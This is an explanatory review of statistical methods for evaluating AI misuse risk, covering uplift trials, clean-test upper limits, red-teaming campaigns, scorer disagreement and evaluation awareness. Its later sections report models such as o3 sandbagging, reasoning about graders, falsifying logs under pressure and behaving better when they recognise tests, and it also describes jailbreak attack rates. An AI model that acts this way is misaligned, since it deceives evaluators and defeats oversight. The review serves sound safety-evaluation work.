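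Few good trials exist. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published tests of language models on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and only one released its data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that researchers use "uplift" in several senses. It recommends stating which AI system a trial tested, on which people, for what outcome, and compared with what alternative.

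### Phishing emails by machines and experts

The choice of alternative makes a large difference in the 2024 phishing study by Heiding and colleagues. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of phishing email:

| Email | How the researchers produced it | Share who clicked |
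|---|---|---|
| Control | Adapted from ordinary spam | 12% |
| Expert | Written by people using established techniques of persuasion | 54% |
| AI | Researched and written automatically for each recipient | 54% |
| AI with human help | As above, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The AI emails had an uplift ratio of 4.5 compared with the control email, which suggests a large benefit for a criminal who would otherwise send ordinary spam. Compared with the expert email, the ratio was 1, which suggests little benefit for a criminal who already writes persuasively. Emails written by an ordinary person without a chatbot might be the fairest comparison for many criminals, but no group in the study received them.

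Each group had only about 25 people, so the true share who would click on the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%. The equal scores therefore don't prove that the AI was as persuasive as the experts. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different one for each person.

The AI's clearest advantage was its low cost. The researchers spent about 34 minutes per person when they did the same work by hand for four people. The automated system cost about four cents per email, or $40 for 1,000. A criminal might gain a great deal from automation even if each email were no more persuasive than an expert's.

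A more recent study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), asked people how suspicious AI-written emails seemed, since measuring clicks from the intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns. Asking is safer for participants but less informative about fraud, because someone who finds an email believable may still not click the link.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers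 were off, so they could not have caused the result.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), an uplift ratio of 0.79. If two more people with language models had succeeded, their group would have had the higher completion rate.

The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19% without the models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

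Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a stricter approach to claiming that a model is safe, in which researchers decide in advance how much uplift is acceptable and then show that the data rule out anything larger. They give a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect worth detecting. The trial is evidence against an increase that large, at least for these models and people. Whether a doubling would be acceptable depends on the harm, and few people would accept twice as many amateurs able to make a dangerous virus.

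Other results suggest that the models helped a little. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks and estimated an uplift ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, though the range of the estimate included no benefit. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

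Recruiting more people would help, but even a large study can end up with small groups. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams, spread over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the teams were split evenly across these four fields and the three groups in each, each group would have about 44 teams, fewer than the number of people in either half of the laboratory trial.

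Written biology tasks gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than novices using them. A good written answer evidently does not guarantee success in the laboratory, where people also need manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

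However, lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The same trial might therefore turn out differently today, but only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to more successes. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

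An uplift trial also covers only the task its organisers chose, so it cannot reveal an unfamiliar misuse. Red teaming can help identify tasks that deserve a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend using it as an early warning of what attackers could do with a new model, such as automating every stage of a hacking attack. They doubt that developers are the best people to do this, because a company that builds the most powerful attack it can may have to admit that it cannot prevent that attack. This gives developers more reason than outside testers to avoid looking for such attacks.

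## What a clean test result shows about how often harm occurs

Uplift trials are slow and expensive, so most evidence about a model before release comes from sending it prompts and scoring the replies. A clean result puts an upper limit on how often the harm occurs in response to requests like those in the test, but real users may send different requests.

### The upper limit from a clean test

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to a share p of some kind of request, so it handles any one request safely with probability 1 − p. A tester sends n of these requests. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful reply is

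(1 − p)^n

At a harm rate of 1%, for example, 100 requests would produce no harmful reply 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time.

To find an upper limit on the harm rate, we look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Anna's 500 refused requests for a scam email therefore put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the harm rate, but only for direct requests.

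Kaur applies the same calculation to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. Over a million similar requests, that result is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 5,700 harmful replies.

The 95% doesn't mean that the harm rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. It means that a model with a harm rate above the limit would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. A model with a somewhat lower harm rate could easily have done so. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 520 prompts comes out clean 59% of the time. Kaur calls this false certification, and the table shows how likely it is for tests of different sizes:

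| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If the true rate of harm is 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of false certification below 5%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

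### How much weight a clean result deserves

The likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change someone's mind. For a clean result, it is the chance of seeing that result if the model is risky, divided by the chance of seeing it if the model is safer:

likelihood ratio = (1 − p_risky)^n / (1 − p_safer)^n

A ratio of 1 means a clean result is equally likely under both possibilities and so provides no evidence for either. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly a clean result favours the safer possibility.

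Suppose a developer says that it has halved a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and a test of 520 prompts produces no harmful responses. This would happen about 0.5% of the time at the old rate and 7.4% of the time at the new one, so the likelihood ratio of the old rate to the new is about 0.07. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should be about 93% confident in the lower one after the test.

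Now suppose the developer claims to have reduced the rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. A clean result would happen 59% of the time at the old rate and 77% at the new one, a ratio of 0.77. It should raise the same person's confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to about 56%, because 520 prompts would probably miss such a rare harm at either rate.

A single harmful reply can also be weaker evidence of frequent harm than it seems. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful replies, and at 0.5% they should produce two or three. Getting exactly one is therefore about seven times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur calculates that, in this example, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful reply, on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the lower rate, so this doesn't mean that a clean result could cancel out a failure, which still proves that the model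 can produce the harm.

Comparing two models' harm rates usually takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. About 300 prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%, a tester would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts each, the chance is only 23%.

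### Common harms and rare harms

We can turn the likelihood ratio around to calculate how many prompts a developer needs for a clean result of a given strength. The table compares each harm rate with one half as high:

| Strength of a clean result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the lower rate by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
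| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The stakes determine how strong a clean result must be to justify release. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model initially seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe, release makes sense only if a clean result is at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one.

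Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an illustrative limit on what a developer could feasibly run. With that many prompts, a clean result can favour the lower rate by a factor of two only if the higher rate is above about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, no clean test within the limit can provide even this much evidence. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger tests of such harms and rely on other kinds of evidence.

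Running a million prompts would move this boundary to about 1 in 720,000. A stricter scoring rule that counts borderline replies as harmful would raise the measured harm rate and might make a rare harm detectable again. But the test would then measure a broader category of replies, and the developer might no longer learn much from a clean result about the most dangerous ones.

Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and credits the zero-event limit to a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand. Anyone can check the formulas, so the paper's origin matters little for them. The harm rates are a greater weakness, because developers publish few estimates and Kaur had to assume them. The paper therefore shows how many prompts a harm of a given rarity would require, but not how rare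 any real harm is. Kaur doesn't claim, for example, that help with biological weapons falls below the boundary.

### Similar prompts and repeated replies

The formulas treat every prompt as an independent trial. But test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and near-copies add little evidence, as with the scam emails aimed at grandmothers and grandfathers.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by the "design effect":

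design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With families of 10 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit on the harm rate rises from 0.57% to roughly 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, they are equivalent to about 153, and the limit rises to roughly 2%. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for formal limits.

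It also matters whether the developer counts prompts or replies. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sent the model 328 harmful prompts, sampled five replies to each, and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced a reply worse than a standard refusal. The share of the 1,640 replies that were harmful would better predict what users receive, but Anthropic did not report how many replies were harmful.

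Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much difference repeating a request makes in five small models that anyone can download. They used 313 plainly harmful requests without jailbreaks. For each request, they generated one reply by taking the model's most likely next token at each step, then sampled 10,000 replies at random. Another language model judged whether the replies were harmful.

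| Model | Requests with a harmful most-likely reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful reply even if none had. The much lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge made mistakes less often than that, at least on that model's replies. Some of the increase could still be due to the judge's mistakes.

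Rewording a request can affect a test's result more than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request without trying to create jailbreaks. When they asked Qwen for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful reply at 1 in 5,000. Asking how people could spread xenophobic beliefs "most potently" raised the estimate to 45%. A tester who tried only the first wording could easily have recorded a clean result.

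### Why skilled testers can be worth thousands of prompts

A skilled tester changes approach after each refusal, so the tester's messages are not independent. Kaur argues that the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages. To run a second trial, another tester would have to start again without knowing what the first had tried.

A red-teaming campaign counts as only one trial, but it can be much more informative than a single prompt. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptably safe is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 1/9. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence for a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. Kaur chose these figures as an illustration, and nobody has measured them for a real red team.

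The campaign is so informative because it usually succeeds against unsafe models and usually fails against acceptable ones. Readers can't judge how much evidence a clean result provides from the attack success rate alone. If campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, even five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than the single failed campaign above. If they succeed equally often against both, a failure provides no evidence.

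To find out how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, the developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the harmful behaviour. The testers attack it in the same way as the model they are evaluating, ideally without knowing which is which. If they rarely find the behaviour in the control, not finding it in the other model is only weak evidence that it is absent. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

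A small control experiment may still leave much uncertainty. If testers find the behaviour in 9 out of 10 campaigns against the control, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. At that rate, a failed campaign would favour the safer possibility by a factor of only about two, instead of nine. The developer also needs to know how often the campaign succeeds against acceptable models, which is harder to measure because the developer must first establish that a model is acceptable. A model that recognises a test may also be harder to expose than the control was.

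Positive controls are useful for fixed prompts too, because they test the scoring. If the scorer detects only half of all harmful replies, a clean result on 520 prompts puts an upper limit of about 1.15% on the harm rate, twice the limit for a scorer that detects them all.

In Anthropic's private test of its classifiers, none of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak. If each participant counts as one independent campaign, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6% on the share of similar participants who would succeed. In the later public contest, one of 339 participants (0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. At that rate, a group of 183 would find none about 58% of the time. The two results could therefore differ by chance alone, even if Anthropic had not changed the safeguard between them.

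### Clean results on tasks with several steps

Some harms require an AI agent to complete several steps, such as renting a server and then copying itself there. An agent may almost never complete all of them in a test, so testers sometimes place it at the start of each step and record whether it completes that step.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate what it means if the agent fails every time. In one example, a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. The testers want to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in real use. Whether they can do so depends on how many attempts it gets and what happens when it fails:

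- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the result supports the claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps.
- If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the result supports the claim for only 10 attempts.

In the first case, the agent needs four successes in a row, but in the second it can fail many times between successes. For example, an agent that loses its login after every mistake has to start again, while one that can save its work needs to get past each obstacle only once.

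These figures depend on the assumption that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this assumption. An agent that reaches the third step on its own may have learned something along the way that it would not know if testers had placed it there.

### Forecasting rare harms from small tests

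A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests before users send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures across far more requests than they had tested.

Jones and colleagues use information that a clean result leaves out. A model may refuse two requests, yet be far more likely to answer one than the other if someone keeps asking. The researchers call the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour its "elicitation probability". They measure how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities in a test rise as the number of requests grows.

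In the following invented example, the exponent halves each time the number of requests increases tenfold. If this pattern continues, a test of 1,000 requests can predict what will happen with 100,000:

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^−8, or 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 100 | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10^−2, or 1 in 100 | Test |
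| 10,000 | 10^−1, or 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−0.5, or about 1 in 3 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), then fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests. The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The theory shows that the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which case the score of the riskiest request rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests.

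To test the method, researchers had a version of Claude write up to 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they calculated the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence containing dangerous information. This calculation is much quicker than sampling thousands of replies, but it misses other wordings of the same information. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

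When the extreme-value method used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of its forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For a wider set of forecasts of the riskiest request, the reported figure was 72%. The average error in that set was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far out. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. Underestimating less often is an important advantage, because an underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

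Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 replies to each request and counted those that contained a key piece of dangerous information. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest request would produce that information in more than half of attempts.

The largest deployments in these experiments were about 1,000 times the size of the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of requests, but checking this would be too expensive. They assume that requests after release come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's refusals. Good–Turing estimates fail for a red team when similar assumptions are false.

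*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds on the method and identifies another way it can fail. If a kind of task is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear after release, the fitted line describes only the other tasks and may badly underestimate the risk. Suppose that one request in 10,000 asks for a scam email as part of a stage play. A test of 1,000 requests would have about a 10% chance of including one, but 100,000 requests after release would include about ten. The straight-line assumption is also false for several common distributions, including the bell curve, according to the same paper.

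### Newer methods

Measuring a very small elicitation probability directly can take tens of thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the change. For example, if the altered model produces a particular harmful reply 20% of the time and the original produces it once in 50,000 times, each appearance of that reply counts as 1/10,000 of a reply.

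This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately forecast the highest risk among requests they had set aside. However, they had divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups, and the set-aside group was only a little over twice the size of the other. Forecasting the highest risk among new kinds of request at a far larger scale would be much harder. The method also requires access to a model's inner workings, so outside testers generally can't use it on commercial models such as ChatGPT.

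*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and replies. The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, 10% of those pass a second, and 10% of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. By searching near the prompts that pass each threshold, the researchers can reach severe behaviour with as few as 200 prompts.

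Eshra and colleagues have so far tested their method on excessively long and repetitive replies, not on dangerous instructions. They also drew the prompts from an artificial source that they built from another model's vocabulary. They therefore caution that their probabilities are useful for comparing models under fixed conditions but don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

OpenAI has tried to forecast rates of bad behaviour in actual use by having a new model respond to real conversations from an earlier one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as an addition to red teaming. According to The Decoder, the method correctly predicted 92% of the time whether the rate would rise or fall.

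Predicting the size of the rate was harder. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI's researchers compared the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with estimates from deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories of forbidden content. These included all four categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 since the previous model, but only two of the five where the rate had changed less.

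Eshra and colleagues note that the simulation is still less precise for rarer behaviours. If it replays 100,000 conversations and finds no harmful reply, then by the rule of three the harm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 33,000.

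## Whether test results describe a model in use

These calculations are valid only if the replies are scored correctly, the test requests resemble the ones users will send, and the model behaves the same way in a test as outside it. If any of these conditions is not met, adding more prompts will not fix the problem.

### Who decides that a reply is harmful

A test with thousands of replies usually needs a program to score them. Some programs look for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and count every reply without one as a success for the attacker. Others are classifiers trained on examples of harmful text, or general language models with written instructions for judging harm.

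*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming to see how they defined harm. Only five developed their own definition, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to whichever program did the scoring.

The researchers then gave the same replies to eight scoring programs. They used the 520 requests in AdvBench to attack two of Meta's models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of their attacks, called GCG, adds a string of apparently meaningless characters to each request. The first author also scored the 1,040 replies to this attack by hand. Two of the programs ranked the models in opposite orders:

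| Scored by | Attack success rate, Llama 2 | Attack success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The first author | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The other six programs scored the models within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer because it missed 16 of the 26 harmful replies that the author had found, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool, which checks the reply without the request, made the opposite mistake. Of the 40 Llama 3 replies it flagged, 32 appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A model that names what it is refusing to do can therefore look more dangerous than one that refuses without giving details.

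The HarmBench difference could be due to chance once one allows for the number of comparisons, and a second person might have labelled some replies differently. Larger differences can appear under every scoring method. Another attack, which disables the part of a model's internal activity that leads it to refuse, succeeded at least 65% of the time under all eight scoring programs, while GCG succeeded less than 8% of the time under each. The choice of scorer matters most when two systems have similar results, as a new model and its predecessor often do.

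Some disagreements between the programs that judge responses are about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two programs flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues distinguish between complying with a request and producing something that could hurt someone, and the programs differed in how much weight they gave each. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When one program rated harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

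### When two attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they are estimates of comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

In a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, one scored 89% and the other 31%, but the scores were not comparable. For each request, the researchers generated 392 replies with the first method and judged the most promising one, while they generated only one reply with the second. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is about 98%, so the first method could have scored higher simply because it had more attempts.

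Chouldechova and colleagues then sent harmful requests to a version of Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With 50 attempts per request, at a setting that makes replies more random, they succeeded on 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same model had reported 31% for a single attempt without a jailbreak and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated attempts.

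Measurement validity can fail even if both tests use the same scorer, because the scorer may make different mistakes on different models:

measured rate = (share of harmful replies flagged × true rate) + (share of safe replies flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose attacks on two models succeed half the time, and the scorer classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly. If it flags 90% of the first model's harmful replies and 30% of its safe ones, the measured success rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful replies and 16% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks safer although the two are equally vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scorer's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack.

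Test prompts can also be invalid because they don't ask for anything harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited. A high attack success rate on such prompts may just mean that the model answers reasonable questions.

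They do not extend these criticisms to red teaming meant only to find examples of harmful behaviour. A tester who gets a model to write a working scam email does not need to compare success rates.

### How test prompts differ from real ones

Kaur compared the test sets AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, measuring similarity in both wording and meaning. Prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 in wording and 0.19 in meaning. The average similarity between test prompts and users' queries was about 0.06 on both measures.

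Some of this gap is unsurprising, since questions about a single topic, such as cookery, would also resemble each other more than they resembled the mix of things people ask a chatbot. But Kaur also found that, on other measures, the two test sets differed from each other about as much as they differed from the users' queries, so combining them would not produce a sample of ordinary use.

Kaur acknowledges that attackers' queries differ from ordinary ones. A test set could therefore be very unlike ordinary conversations and still closely resemble what criminals send, as its designers intended. Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to check this, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Kaur considers building one more urgent than adding prompts to the existing sets.

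Language is an obvious difference to check, since the AdvBench requests are in English. If a model refused every harmful request in English but granted every one in Welsh, a million English prompts would still produce no harmful answers. Kaur also cites successful attacks that put a request into code, the past tense or a role-play. Length is another difference, because single messages cannot show whether safeguards weaken over a long conversation.

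Users may also send the same message as a tester to a system that is set up differently. A company that builds a customer-service assistant gives the model standing instructions, which may make it more cautious or more compliant. The company may connect the model to tools it did not have in the test.

### Recognising a test

If a test does not resemble real use, a model may recognise that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If it makes the model behave better, the test will overstate the model's safety.

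Recognising a test is different from deliberately doing badly in it, which researchers call sandbagging. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test for sandbagging on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. In the test, o3 is told that it is being evaluated and that a high score will prevent its release. The released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of runs, although it had the same information in every run.

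In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that o3 sometimes remarked in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment. They traced this habit to a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 made such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI was not training it on alignment tests. The share in tests of ability stayed at zero.

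More recent training runs have produced a similar rise in what Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, which includes any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. When such reasoning disappears, it may be unclear why. In one test that puts the model under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs between a late point in the ability training and o3's release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to be honest or learned not to write down its thoughts about the graders.

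### What developers report about awareness

System cards usually report how often a model states that it is in a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), developers typically have another language model look for such statements in the tested model's reasoning. Researchers can also ask the model whether it is being tested, or look for signs of awareness in its internal activity.

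Stated awareness of being tested has become common enough to interfere with safety assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the subject also came up when Apollo and METR, another testing organisation, reviewed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the same post, Anthropic's later model Mythos behaved as though it recognised tests without leaving any trace in its reasoning, which a count of statements would miss.

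Heidari and colleagues looked for the same gap in six models that anyone can download. They built a probe, a simple calculation on a model's internal activity, from pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator. At its best, the probe could rank a test question and a real conversation in the right order more than 70% of the time in all six models. But a language model that read the replies found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of them, and the probe's scores barely predicted which replies would contain one.

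If a model rarely says that it is being tested, this is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. But the probe may partly respond to the style of exam questions, so a positive reading doesn't show that the model has recognised a test.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

One way to find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern in the model's internal activity. Anthropic weakened patterns associated with this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this made the model more likely to misbehave in some tests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says one would expect this result if recognising the tests had been affecting the model's behaviour.

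Another method is to insert or delete statements about testing in the model's written reasoning, but the results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which these edits changed how often models acted covertly, and work by Knecht and colleagues in which they had at most small effects on open models' answers.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the 5,000 neurons (individual units inside a model) whose activity changed most when the model mentioned a test. Between 12.6% and 51.8% of replies had contained such a mention, and holding these neurons at their usual level cut that share to 1.4% or less. In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in replies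 that had not mentioned a test. The loss of the mentions explained only 4% to 10% of this drop in refusals, and about half of the drop came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusing.

Steering against awareness may therefore weaken refusal directly. If a model misbehaves more after steering, this does not prove that recognising the test had made it behave well. The same could apply to the Sonnet 4.5 result, although Feng and colleagues did not study that model.

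Other evidence does suggest that awareness of being tested can inflate safety scores. Bharadwaj describes a study by the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of the open model OLMo, which differed only in how much reinforcement learning they had received. The later version mentioned tests more often, and the study found that such awareness inflated measured safety. However, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a study of several open models, found that the effect varied from model to model, so a developer cannot correct its results with a standard adjustment.

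Researchers have also tested steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then used steering to make it behave in the test as it did with real users. Steering can therefore reveal a difference that researchers trained into a model, but it may work less well on one that arose by itself. It also requires access to the model's inner workings.

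### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can make tests both more realistic and harder to recognise by using real conversations. OpenAI did this in the simulation that it used to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
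2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count the familiar kinds.
4. After release, repeat the count on real conversations to check the forecast.

OpenAI compared signs of awareness in GPT-5.2 across real use, simulated use and traditional tests:

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
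|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classifies the conversation as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
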